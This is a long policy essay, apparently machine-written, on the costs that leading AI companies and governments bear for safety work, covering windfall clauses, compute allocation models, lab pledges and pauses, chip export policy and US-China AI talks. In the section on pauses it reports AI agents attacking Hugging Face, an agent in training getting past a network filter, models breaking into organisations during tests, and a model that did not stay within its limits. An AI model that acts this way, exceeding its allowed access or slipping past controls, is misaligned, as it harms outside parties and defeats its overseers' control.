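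American policymakers value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 per person a year, or 5 to 6 percent of GDP. Removing only half of the risk would be worth half as much.

Jones's fuller model also accounts for how well the spending works. In many of the cases he examines, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified, even if people care nothing about future generations. For the United States that is about $300 billion a year, roughly 13 times Anthropic's annualized compute spending in mid-2026.

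The estimate depends most on how effective the spending is, which nobody has measured. There may be too few good researchers or ideas to absorb $300 billion a year, in which case the later billions would achieve very little. The estimate also includes the lives of a whole population, so it suits a government's budget better than a company's. Gan notes that Jones ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

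### A share of future profits

Under a windfall clause, a company promises in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits it earns from AI. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020. The payment depends on the company's profits as a share of world output, with a higher rate on each higher slice of profit, like income tax.

Suppose a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on the slice between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent on the slice between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that. If world output is $100 trillion, a company that earns $100 billion pays nothing. One that earns $2 trillion pays $9 billion on the second slice and $200 billion on the third, or about 10 percent of its profits. The promise is easy to sign because it costs today's companies almost nothing.

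O'Keefe's main aim was to share the wealth from AI, but the clause could also make a race safer. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add it to the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In that model the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, which is how bad a company finds a rival's victory compared with a disaster. If the winner has to give much of the prize to good causes, losing becomes less bad, so effective enmity falls. It becomes

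*e*(1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τd*),

where *e* is the original enmity and *τ* is the share pledged. The last term, *d*, is how bad a company finds it that money goes to those causes, on the same scale from 0 to 1.

The table applies their formulas to a leader with a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 1 and a *d* of 0.2. A payoff of 1 means winning safely and keeping everything.

| Share of the prize pledged | Effective enmity | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff | Second company's payoff |
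|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 80% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 10 percent | 0.92 | 78% | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 50 percent | 0.56 | 64% | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 83 percent | 0.20 | 0% | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Both companies do best by pledging most of the prize, because this makes them much more likely to survive and keep the rest. However, the sample schedule takes only about 10 percent from a company that earns $2 trillion, too little to change the race much. A clause with rates low enough for companies to sign may therefore share some wealth without making anyone more careful.

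Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that nobody pays while others free ride. They find that companies gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous, and rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead. But a company with profits that large might be powerful enough to ignore its promise. The money also arrives after the dangerous period, too late to fund research that would have made it safer.

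### Whether a larger lead allows a larger payment

How much a leader can afford also depends on how far ahead it is. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a 2023 model by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, in which competitors divide their spending between safety and performance. In this model too, a very large lead lets a competitor spend more on safety, but a small lead can be worse for safety than none, because the competitors behind may give up safety to catch up.

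A small government subsidy to the leader could therefore make everyone less safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager think governments would probably do better to base subsidies on companies' conduct, for instance by giving cheaper compute to those that pass a safety audit.

### Who gives up the compute

A lab that uses more compute for safety has to take it from customers or from capability research. Gan compares what the lab would lose by each choice. The comparison starts from the full-speed case in Gan's model of competing labs, where capability research gets 50 percent of compute, safety research gets 5 percent and customers get the rest.

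A regulator wants the lowest possible risk, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent (about two months' worth) of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. No capability milestone may arrive more than 12 months late.

Taking compute for safety from customers lets every model arrive on time but gives people less use of it, while taking it from capability research delays every later model. Moving one percentage point of compute from capability research to safety delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months, or about three days. This gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each new level of capability, so it removes 25 percent more danger than moving the same amount from customers.

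The delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes available when capability research ends. How much the wait for compute matters depends on how much of the extra compute they could use. Some of it might be useless to them, for example if a company built it for training and it works poorly for serving customers.

The next table shows the cost of moving one more percentage point into safety after customers have given up enough to raise safety's share to 14.8 percent. Gan measures cost on an index where all the services customers would receive during the takeoff period are worth 31.3.

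| Share of compute that customers can use after the takeoff | Cost if customers pay | Cost if capability research pays | Cheaper source of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 percent | 0.39 | 0.37 | Capability research |
| 63.5 percent | 0.39 | 0.49 | Neither |
| 95 percent | 0.39 | 0.66 | Customers |

The 63.5 percent threshold comes from comparing these costs with the danger each source removes. A point from capability research removes 25 percent more danger than a point from current service, so it is worth taking at a cost up to 25 percent higher, or 0.49 instead of 0.39. In every row, 0.30 of the cost of a point from capability research comes from better models arriving later. The rest comes from waiting for the extra compute, and it reaches 0.19 when customers can use 63.5 percent of the total. Above that share, customers lose less by giving up some service now.

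### Paying early

At this budget, the timing of safety work matters more than its source. In the next table, customers pay for all of the safety work, so no model is delayed. The last column starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, which Gan uses as a lower scenario. The 14.2 percent figure comes from the same formulas.

| Share of compute for safety | Risk, if 75% at full speed | Risk, if 25% at full speed |
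|---|---|---|
| 5 percent throughout | 75% | 25% |
| 14.8 percent throughout | 57.7% | 16.3% |
| 25.8 percent at first, then 5 percent | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| More than a third at first, then less at each stage down to 5 percent | 51.0% | 13.8% |

Safety work reduces the danger only from models that come after it, so it does more good when done early. Customers also lose less when a lab moves a given share of its chips to safety work early on, because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models then.

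In the third row, safety gets 25.8 percent of compute and capability research gets 50 percent. Safety's share is then 34 percent of all research compute, almost exactly the third that Bengio and his co-authors asked for. Once the lab is 30 percent of the way through the capability gains, safety falls to 9 percent of research compute. On these numbers, a third is about right at the beginning but too much later.

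Cutting capability research as well would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point. So in this model a leading company can greatly increase its safety work without giving up its lead in capability. It gives up service to customers instead, and someone who defines leadership as market reach would consider that a serious loss.

### What could change the answer

The result about who should give up compute is less stable than the result about timing. If capability research uses more than about 64 percent of compute, taking compute from it sacrifices less than taking it from customers, however much customers could use later. This cutoff is separate from the 63.5 percent threshold, which applies to the customers' share afterwards.

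Anthropic may have crossed the 64 percent threshold. According to Gan, at least 62 percent of the company's compute spending in 2025 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026. On the newer figure, the money for extra safety work should come from capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users, internal use and safety research, so the share for capability research could still be below 64 percent. OpenAI's share for research and development fell from about three-quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025. A law that named one funding source could be wrong for one of these companies, or become wrong within a year.

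Other assumptions can also reverse the answer.

- Gan assumes that the value of services rises with the square root of compute, so twice the compute makes them 41 percent more valuable. If extra compute is worth less to customers than that, capability research may be the better source in every case. If it is worth more, customers may be.
- With a larger budget, customers have little compute left, and each further point hurts them more. At three times the baseline budget, capability research is cheaper whatever happens afterwards.
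- Slowing capability research removes more danger only if safety research is productive. The advantage disappears at about a sixth of the assumed productivity.

The risk figures need even more caution. Gan made the generous assumption that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, and set the productivity of safety research to match. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If the danger instead continues at full strength afterwards and declines only as safety knowledge grows, the chance of catastrophe under a nearly identical constant rule is 99 percent.

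The model also has only one lab, and the 12-month limit stands in for its rivals. A real company that rationed its customers could lose them to a competitor for good. Because the index doesn't count lost revenue, it makes customer funding look cheaper to the company than it would be. The drop from 75 to 51 percent is therefore better read as an argument for doing safety work early than as a forecast.

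### Promises of compute and money

OpenAI made the clearest promise of compute. In July 2023 it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to keeping control of AI smarter than people. That amount was fixed, while the company kept buying chips. If its compute doubled every year, a fifth of its 2023 compute would be little more than 1 percent of its total four years later.

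OpenAI doesn't seem to have delivered even that. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that managers repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team never got close to 20 percent. OpenAI broke up the team the same month. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) treats this as evidence that companies neglect catastrophic risks. The four years run until July 2027, but OpenAI has published no accounts that would let anyone check its progress.

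Leaders have more readily promised and delivered money, though mostly in small amounts. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. According to Gan, Anthropic's compute bill for the second quarter of 2026 was $5.56 billion, so $10 million would have covered about four hours of Anthropic's compute.

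Governments have paid more. Britain provided £100 million in 2023 for the team that became the AI Security Institute, and the institute started a £15 million fund for outside alignment research in 2025. Exploratory research especially needs government money because, as Trout points out, it has large upfront costs and competitors can use its results.

Two larger promises cover more than safety. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health research and what it calls AI resilience, without saying how much would go to each. Anthropic has committed $200 million to work with governments on AI's economic effects, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That work may be worthwhile, but it doesn't make AI systems less dangerous.

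### Pauses and withheld releases

In 2026 the leading companies began to contribute by delaying their own work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

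A second pause followed in September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that OpenAI stopped all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with outside tools. The company said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, but gave no date.

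Anthropic also paused some of its work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

Companies have also held back finished models, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given.

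Anthropic filed a registration statement in October, before selling shares to the public. Gan reports that the company said in it that it had delayed releases and limited early access to models so that safety measures could keep up. This is stronger evidence than a blog post, because investors can sue over false statements in a filing. But the company also warned that future models might develop too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

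Withholding a release sets a company back less than pausing training, because work on the next model continues. It protects the public from misuse, but the danger inside the company remains.

The filing also indicates how much more Anthropic is willing to do for safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the company will keep its promise to admit outside evaluators but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The evaluators still lack full employee-like access.

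The table sets the main promises and decisions against what had happened by December 2026.

| Form of cost | Promise or decision | Delivery | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | OpenAI, 2023: 20 percent of its existing compute over four years | Team broken up in 2024, reportedly far short of 20 percent | Gan; Trout; *Fortune* |
| Money | Frontier Model Forum, 2023: over $10 million | Fund set up for outside researchers | Frontier Model Forum |
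| Money | Britain, 2023: £100 million | AI Security Institute in operation | British government |
| Time | OpenAI, August 2026: pause in part of its training | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | OpenAI |
| Time | OpenAI, September 2026: wider pause until safeguards improve | Training stopped, with no date for resuming | Press Trust of India |
| Time | Anthropic, August 2026: pause in riskier training | Several weeks | Anthropic |
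| Lost customers | OpenAI, September 2026: no October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release shelved | Reuters |
| Disclosure | Anthropic and OpenAI, September 2026: employee-like access for evaluators | Incomplete | Mowshowitz |
| Shared profits | Anthropic, October 2026: $200 million to study economic effects | Commitment only | Hindustan Times |

Leaders have kept their short, specific promises best and the largest promise of compute worst. That promise would also have taken the most from capability research.

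### Whether the pauses cost either company its position

OpenAI's August pause didn't keep it from sharing first place. On 7 September the testing company Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Later that month Claude Opus 5.5 moved ahead by five points. OpenAI's second pause can't have caused that gap, because Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September, only two days after the incident that led to the pause.

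Investors weren't scared off either. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reported estimates of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion for Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue growth did slow to 45 percent in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz doesn't blame the pauses and expects growth to pick up again.

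There is no sign that either company lost its position by pausing, but for several reasons this is weak evidence that a leader can pause without falling far behind.

First, both companies paused in August, so neither could gain much on the other. This was closer to a brief common rule than to one company's sacrifice, so it doesn't show what would happen if a leader stopped alone.

The effects may also take longer to appear. GPT-6 Astra began rolling out six days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, so OpenAI must have done most of the work on it before the pause. Any damage would show up in later models. OpenAI may have given up a chance to retake first place by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but nobody outside the company can compare that model with its rivals.

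Losing two weeks could matter in competition between companies, since a model typically spends seven weeks in first place. But estimates of the American lead over China differ by months depending on the method, so a two-week loss would not show up in them.

Revenue is also a poor guide, because a company short of compute may earn more for a while after it stops some training. Anthropic has said that demand for its compute usually exceeds supply. Such a company can use the freed chips to serve customers who were waiting. It loses revenue later, if its next model is worse than it would have been.

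Finally, both companies paused to repair their own failures. A company whose agents have attacked outsiders has legal and commercial reasons to stop and fix the problem. The pauses show that leaders will stop for a few weeks after something goes wrong, but Amodei's extra year or two would require them to give up far more time, and to do so before anything had gone wrong.

### Telling safety spending from product spending

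Only part of what a company spends on safety is a sacrifice. Trout gives the example of hallucinations, the false claims that language models present as fact. They cause accidents, but they also put off customers. Companies already have a strong reason to work on the problem, because solving it would give a company a large advantage over its rivals.

Rare catastrophes are different, because preventing them brings in few customers. Suppose a company spends $100 million making its model more reliable and earns $120 million more as a result. It also spends $10 million testing whether the model might escape human control, and earns nothing from that. It can truthfully report $110 million of safety spending, but it has given up only $10 million.

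A survey of AI researchers supports this distinction. About 70 percent of them thought safety research should have higher priority. When the examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, about as many thought so, but fewer said the priority should be "much" higher. Trout infers that work on catastrophic risks is the most neglected part. The survey measured opinions, not budgets, so it can't show how large the neglect is.

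Outsiders have tried to estimate the share of safety work from what companies publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares the companies' publications with their reputations for caution. In a discussion of it, one commenter objects that leading labs rarely publish research that would help rivals build stronger models. A lab that publishes its safety work and hides the rest will look much more cautious than it is, while one that publishes a lot of general science, as Google DeepMind does, will look less cautious.

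Even the companies may not know how much they spend on safety. Anthropic runs its compute as one pool and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload" (registration statement, quoted in Gan). Its 6 percent estimate relies on staff labelling one week of work as best they could. If another 10 percent of that work served both safety and capability, the company could have reported anything from 6 to 16 percent. If a rule required a third to go to safety, the company would have a reason to count all of the overlapping work.

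One way around the problem is to charge companies for the danger they create instead of counting what they spend. Trout proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes, ideally through a single insurer that the leading developers own together. The insurer would lose money in a disaster, so it would have reason to demand precautions that work, whatever companies called them. It could also fund shared safety research, and because the developers would own it jointly, none of them could leave that research to the others.

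American nuclear plant owners have a similar arrangement. They jointly own an insurer, which uses the findings of the industry's own inspection body to set premiums. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance. Insurance against an AI disaster, which has never happened, is much harder to price than insurance against a nuclear accident. Insurers also gain nothing from methods that their customers' products don't use, so governments would still have to fund research into entirely new ways of building safe AI.

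## How the chosen definition shapes national strategy and international cooperation

Governments influence what AI leaders pay for public goods through their funding, their export rules and what they offer rivals. These choices depend partly on how a government defines leadership. A state has a reason to keep chips from its competitors if it wants the strongest models, but a reason to sell them if it wants the most customers, and the United States has tried to do both.

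### American strategy before 2025

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that China could replace the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade. The commission also cared about how well the armed forces used AI, but its best-known target was about rank. It wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

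A country can keep such a lead by moving faster or by holding its rival back, and the commission recommended both. It asked Congress to double non-military funding for AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It also wanted Washington to work with the Netherlands and Japan to keep advanced chip-making machines out of China. In October 2022, a month after Jake Sullivan called for as large a lead as possible, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the tools for making them.

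Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 kept capability first but broadened the definition of leadership. It said the United States should lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, use AI for national security, and help to build international rules. It therefore told agencies to attract skilled immigrants, speed up the building of data centres and protect AI companies from foreign spies. It also made the government's AI Safety Institute the main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing, so its definition of leadership included paying for tests.

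In its last week, the Biden administration issued a rule that let eighteen close allies buy American AI chips almost freely, limited how many most other countries could buy, and allowed China and other adversaries almost none. The rule makes sense if leadership means capability, because Chinese labs may end up using chips sold to third countries. But it limits sales to most of the world's customers, so it makes much less sense if leadership means supplying the world. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it.

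### The largest ecosystem

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 announces a race for global dominance and explains what would win it: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". The ecosystem includes chips, models, software, applications and the people who use them. The plan argues that if most countries build on American products, American standards will become the world's standards, and the economic and military benefits will follow.

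An executive order issued the same day made this policy. It told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages, from chips and data storage to models and applications, and told federal agencies to help finance them. The plan warned that countries that couldn't buy from America would turn to its rivals.

But the plan also keeps the older definition. It calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls, including checks on where chips are, and for new controls on components of chip-making machines. It also calls for allies to adopt similar controls, under threat of pressure if they don't. Selling to friendly countries while withholding from China works only as long as officials can distinguish friendly buyers from Chinese ones.

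A government often can't protect its lead in capability and extend its market reach with the same decision. If a data centre in Malaysia wants to buy 10,000 American chips, an official who cares about capability will ask who is going to rent them, because a Chinese lab could train a model there without importing anything. An official who cares about market reach will worry that if Washington refuses, the owner will buy from Huawei and its customers will get used to Chinese hardware. Both worries may be justified, and defining leadership by the size of the ecosystem gives officials no way to weigh one against the other.

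### Chip policy in late 2026

On 16 November 2026, the US administration introduced a rule that aims to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

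The exemption satisfies both definitions. If an American cloud company owns the Malaysian data centre, it can get the chips without a licence, Washington has more control over who rents them, and an American company gets the business. A Malaysian owner has to apply for a licence and wait, which may persuade some countries that American supply is unreliable, the danger Sotiriadis warned about.

Sales to China itself follow a different compromise, in which Washington lets Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 under licence but not the newer Blackwell chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested allowing Blackwell sales in two or three years, once those chips are no longer the most advanced. This approach is closer to the commission's 2021 target of staying a fixed number of generations ahead than to Sullivan's goal of a lead without limit.

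A lead in chip generations can be misleading, though, because labs can partly make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. If a new chip does three times the work of an old one, three old ones do roughly the same work, but they use more electricity and are harder to connect. Selling older chips therefore keeps America ahead in the quality of each chip, but it can narrow the gap in total compute.

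According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they tried to develop their own chips. This counts against the argument that sales make a rival dependent, and it fits Scott Alexander's view that Beijing wants its own chips whatever Washington sells. It doesn't prove him right, because Chinese companies might have ordered more of a better chip.

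Bessent himself usually talks about rank. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In November he complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict some Nvidia chips. The administration asks less of its own companies at home than of its exporters. The signatories of the voluntary White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

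### China's plans

China also began by aiming for the top rank, with a 2017 AI development plan to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its more recent plans put much more weight on using AI and supplying it to others.

The State Council's AI+ initiative of August 2025 is mainly a plan for diffusion. It covers six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its penetration targets are 70 percent for 2027 and more than 90 percent for 2030. A ministry that has to meet these targets will care more about whether factories and hospitals can use a model than whether it is the world's best. Cheap open-weight models suit these targets well, and so does Ding's advice to train many ordinary engineers, although he doubts that China can follow it.

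The initiative's section on international cooperation calls AI an "international public good". The same idea runs through the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China published in Shanghai three days after the American plan. Its 13 points include help for poorer countries, open-source communities, shared infrastructure, common standards and a central role for the United Nations. Premier Li Qiang presented it with a proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China suggested basing in Shanghai. He warned that AI could otherwise become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

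Much of what China offers is not a pure public good. Open-weight models come close, but shared computing centres are rivalrous, and the organisation could offer its training only to members. China would also benefit from supplying these things, because its companies would find new customers and its engineers would help write the standards. The offer could still be sincere, since Kindleberger's stabilising country also gained from the stability it paid for. Developing countries may care more about the price than about China's motive.

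Washington mostly treats the offer as part of a competition for rank. The American Action Plan has a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies, much as Wong and Fedasiuk recommend. Two governments can therefore compete to provide a public good, which may be useful if each tries to provide more than the other. It is less useful if each stays out of the other's institution, because a standard or a warning system is more useful when everyone takes part.

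China is also still pursuing capability. In 2024 the state and its banks put 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, into the third round of a fund for the chip industry. When Chinese companies are ahead, Beijing can be as protective as Washington. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German market report, describes new Chinese export controls on some walking robots, their key components and software. The controls take effect on 29 December, and limits on selected AI products are reportedly coming next.

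### States behind the frontier

Britain, the European Union and India can't expect to lead at the frontier soon, so they look for leadership elsewhere.

| Government | Main document | Where it hopes to lead | What it funds or requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | Safety testing, and home-grown companies in parts of the industry | The AI Security Institute; 20 times as much public compute by 2030 |
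| European Union | AI Act, 2024; AI Continent Action Plan, April 2025 | Rules that foreign companies follow, and AI in industry | Duties for anyone selling AI in Europe; a target of €200 billion in public and private investment |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, March 2024 | Wide and cheap access | About $1.25 billion over five years, partly for subsidised chips |

In its plan, Britain aims to be an "AI maker, not an AI taker", but its most distinctive contribution is a public institute that tests other countries' models. This work does little harm to Britain's ranking, because the country has no frontier lead to lose. The institute does, however, depend on companies choosing to give it access.

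The EU can compel American developers to follow its rules because its market is so large that they would rather comply than leave, even though few European companies build anything comparable. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, making it one of the few common rules already in force for companies from different countries. The Act's burden matters little if leadership means writing the rules, but a great deal if leadership means adopting AI quickly and the paperwork slows adoption.

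India cares most about who gets to use AI. Its national AI mission buys time on thousands of chips and rents it cheaply to start-ups and researchers. When India hosted the global AI summit in February 2026, it emphasized development and practical benefits, whereas Britain had focused the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, on safety.

A smaller country may also control something that everyone else needs. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so American export controls work only if the Netherlands cooperates. The Egyptian news site El Balad, summarising a report from the South China Morning Post, says that the Dutch foreign minister, on a trip to Beijing, opposed an American bill to tighten controls on such machines and called export controls his own country's decision. On the same trip, he and his Chinese counterpart backed international rules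 for military AI. The economist John Gong told the newspaper that Europe lacks the capital, staff and energy to build frontier systems but still has an important role in governing them.

All these governments favour the definition under which they do well, so the definition may be a result of a country's position as much as a cause of its policy. China's robot controls suggest this. The United States offers better evidence that definitions themselves affect policy. Its position in chips hardly changed between January and July 2025, but it went from rationing chips for most of the world to subsidising exports. The president had also changed, however, and Trump might have dropped the rationing whatever his plan said about ecosystems.

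### Why rank leaves less to trade

The political scientist Joseph Grieco (1988) gave a simple formula for the way rivalry gets in the way of deals. A state values an agreement at

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*),

where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* measures how much it minds the difference. If *k* is 0, the state accepts any deal that benefits it. If *k* is large, it turns down a deal that helps it but helps its rival more.

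A government that wants the most capable systems will have a high *k* towards its main competitor, because only one country can be first. One that wants AI in its own hospitals and factories has less reason to mind if another country's hospitals also improve. The gains in the table are invented.

| Possible agreement | American gain | Chinese gain | Who refuses, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about serious incidents | 3 | 3 | Nobody |
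| Share methods for testing models | 2 | 4 | The United States, if its *k* is above 1 |
| Sell China more chips | 1 | 5 | The United States, if its *k* is above 0.25 |
| Slow both countries equally | 4 | 2 | China, if its *k* is above 1 |

With a *k* of 2 on both sides, the warning system is the only deal both governments would accept. They could make some of the other deals acceptable by combining them. If they both shared test methods and slowed down equally, each would gain 6 in total, and neither would have anything to resent. But a combined deal is hard to reach because each government has to trust the other to deliver both parts.

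Defining leadership as market reach leaves some room for agreement. Two suppliers compete for the same customers, but both benefit if the market grows and lose if a disaster frightens customers away. Defining leadership as supplying public goods leaves the most room, provided the suppliers aren't mainly after prestige.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI but announced no agreement. The present talks originated in Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two governments would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026).

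The first round of talks took place in New York in September, as part of US-China trade negotiations. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to the Chinese broadcaster CCTV. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed that each country warn the other about AI incidents, but that chip controls stayed off the agenda.

Trump and Xi approved the plan when Xi visited Washington later that week, but their governments described it slightly differently. The White House fact sheet, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for SI incidents, with the next exchange "by November 2026". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used the term "AI" and put the next round in November. The difference in names seems to matter little,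 since Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.

On 10 November, Bessent described his aims for the talks in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he hoped to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, but told his audience to have no illusions about the countries' differences.

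The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination on safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the two men had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Biden and Xi made a similar agreement in 2024, but only about the use of nuclear weapons. The new one is broader but vaguer. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, and neither government has explained which decisions it covers or how anyone would check.

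BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the presidents also agreed on minimum guardrails. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator and the article doesn't list the guardrails, so the presidents may have agreed on little more than the phrase.

It isn't clear whether the exchange promised for November took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November and were working out the agenda and attendees. No public account of that meeting, or of a postponement, seems to have appeared by early December. The Shenzhen summit included a conversation about AI, which might count as the promised exchange under the White House's wording. But Bessent had described the summit as a way to advance the dialogue, and preparations for a separate round were under way.

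The two governments' agreements so far fit Grieco's formula. They accepted an incident channel, which helps both about equally, and left out chips, where China would gain more. They also agreed to talk about testing, which requires neither to give up much until one has to reveal a useful method. Neither has accepted any limit on how fast its companies may develop AI.

A simpler explanation is that negotiators start with whatever is easy. George Chen, a consultant, made this point about farm trade in an interview with The Straits Times in Shenzhen, saying it is much easier to settle than AI or chips and might build trust. Within AI policy, an incident channel is a similarly easy place to start. If ease alone explains the order, the talks should reach harder subjects as trust grows. But if rank is the obstacle, they should not get past the easy ones, and a narrower American lead would make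 Washington less flexible.

Including AI in the trade talks could help, because Bessent and He also negotiate about tariffs and rare earths and can trade a concession in one area for one in another, as in the combined deal above. But it could also hurt, because the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 and a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the talks on AI. Beijing has already threatened countermeasures over the November chip rule. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, reportedly with AI regulation on the agenda.

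### Would slowing down preserve American dominance?

When Amodei published his proposal for pacing in September, Beijing rejected it and the state newspaper Global Times attacked it. China argues that American calls to slow down serve to preserve American dominance. This argument deserves a serious answer because Amodei wants to combine a slowdown with chip controls that keep China behind.

Whether a slowdown would preserve the lead depends on its design. Suppose China is seven months behind the United States and both countries would otherwise advance at the same speed. The table shows where they would be after a year, with the gap measured in months of progress at full speed. It leaves out anything Chinese labs learn from American ones.

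| Arrangement | Gap after a year | Time China needs to match the current American model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 7 | 7 months |
| Both go at half speed | 7 | 14 months |
| Only the United States goes at half speed | 1 | 1 month |
| Both stop at the level American models have already reached | 0 | None |

An equal speed limit keeps the gap in capability the same but doubles the time China needs to close it. Most people measure the lead in time, so by that measure China would fall further behind by agreeing to the limit. Chinese officials therefore have good reason to be suspicious of such an offer, and more reason if it comes with export controls.

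A common ceiling has the opposite effect, because China can keep advancing until it catches up. The pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model is similar, since the follower races until it has caught up. An American government that cares about rank would hardly accept this, and neither would Amodei.

Defenders of pacing have a fair reply to the charge about motives. Amodei's first two steps would restrict companies in democratic countries before requiring anything of China, and Anthropic committed itself to the first one alone. If the United States slowed down and China did not, the American lead would shrink. People who benefit from warning about a danger can also still be right about it. Xi's call for human control suggests that Beijing takes at least part of that danger seriously.

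The reply is much weaker as a defence of the whole package. If China is asked to give up its chance of catching up in order to reduce a shared risk, it can reasonably ask what it will get in return. Amodei offers it a lower chance of catastrophe. A government that believes his estimate of the danger might think that is enough, but one that doubts his estimate will mainly see what it is giving up.

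This makes modest rules more promising than speed limits, at least to begin with. In the Chinese magazine Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) suggests that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If Chinese and American companies each spent two more weeks on testing, neither country would gain much ground on the other. Each government could also check part of the bargain itself by testing the other country's models after their release. Checking models that companies never release would be harder, and these are often the strongest.
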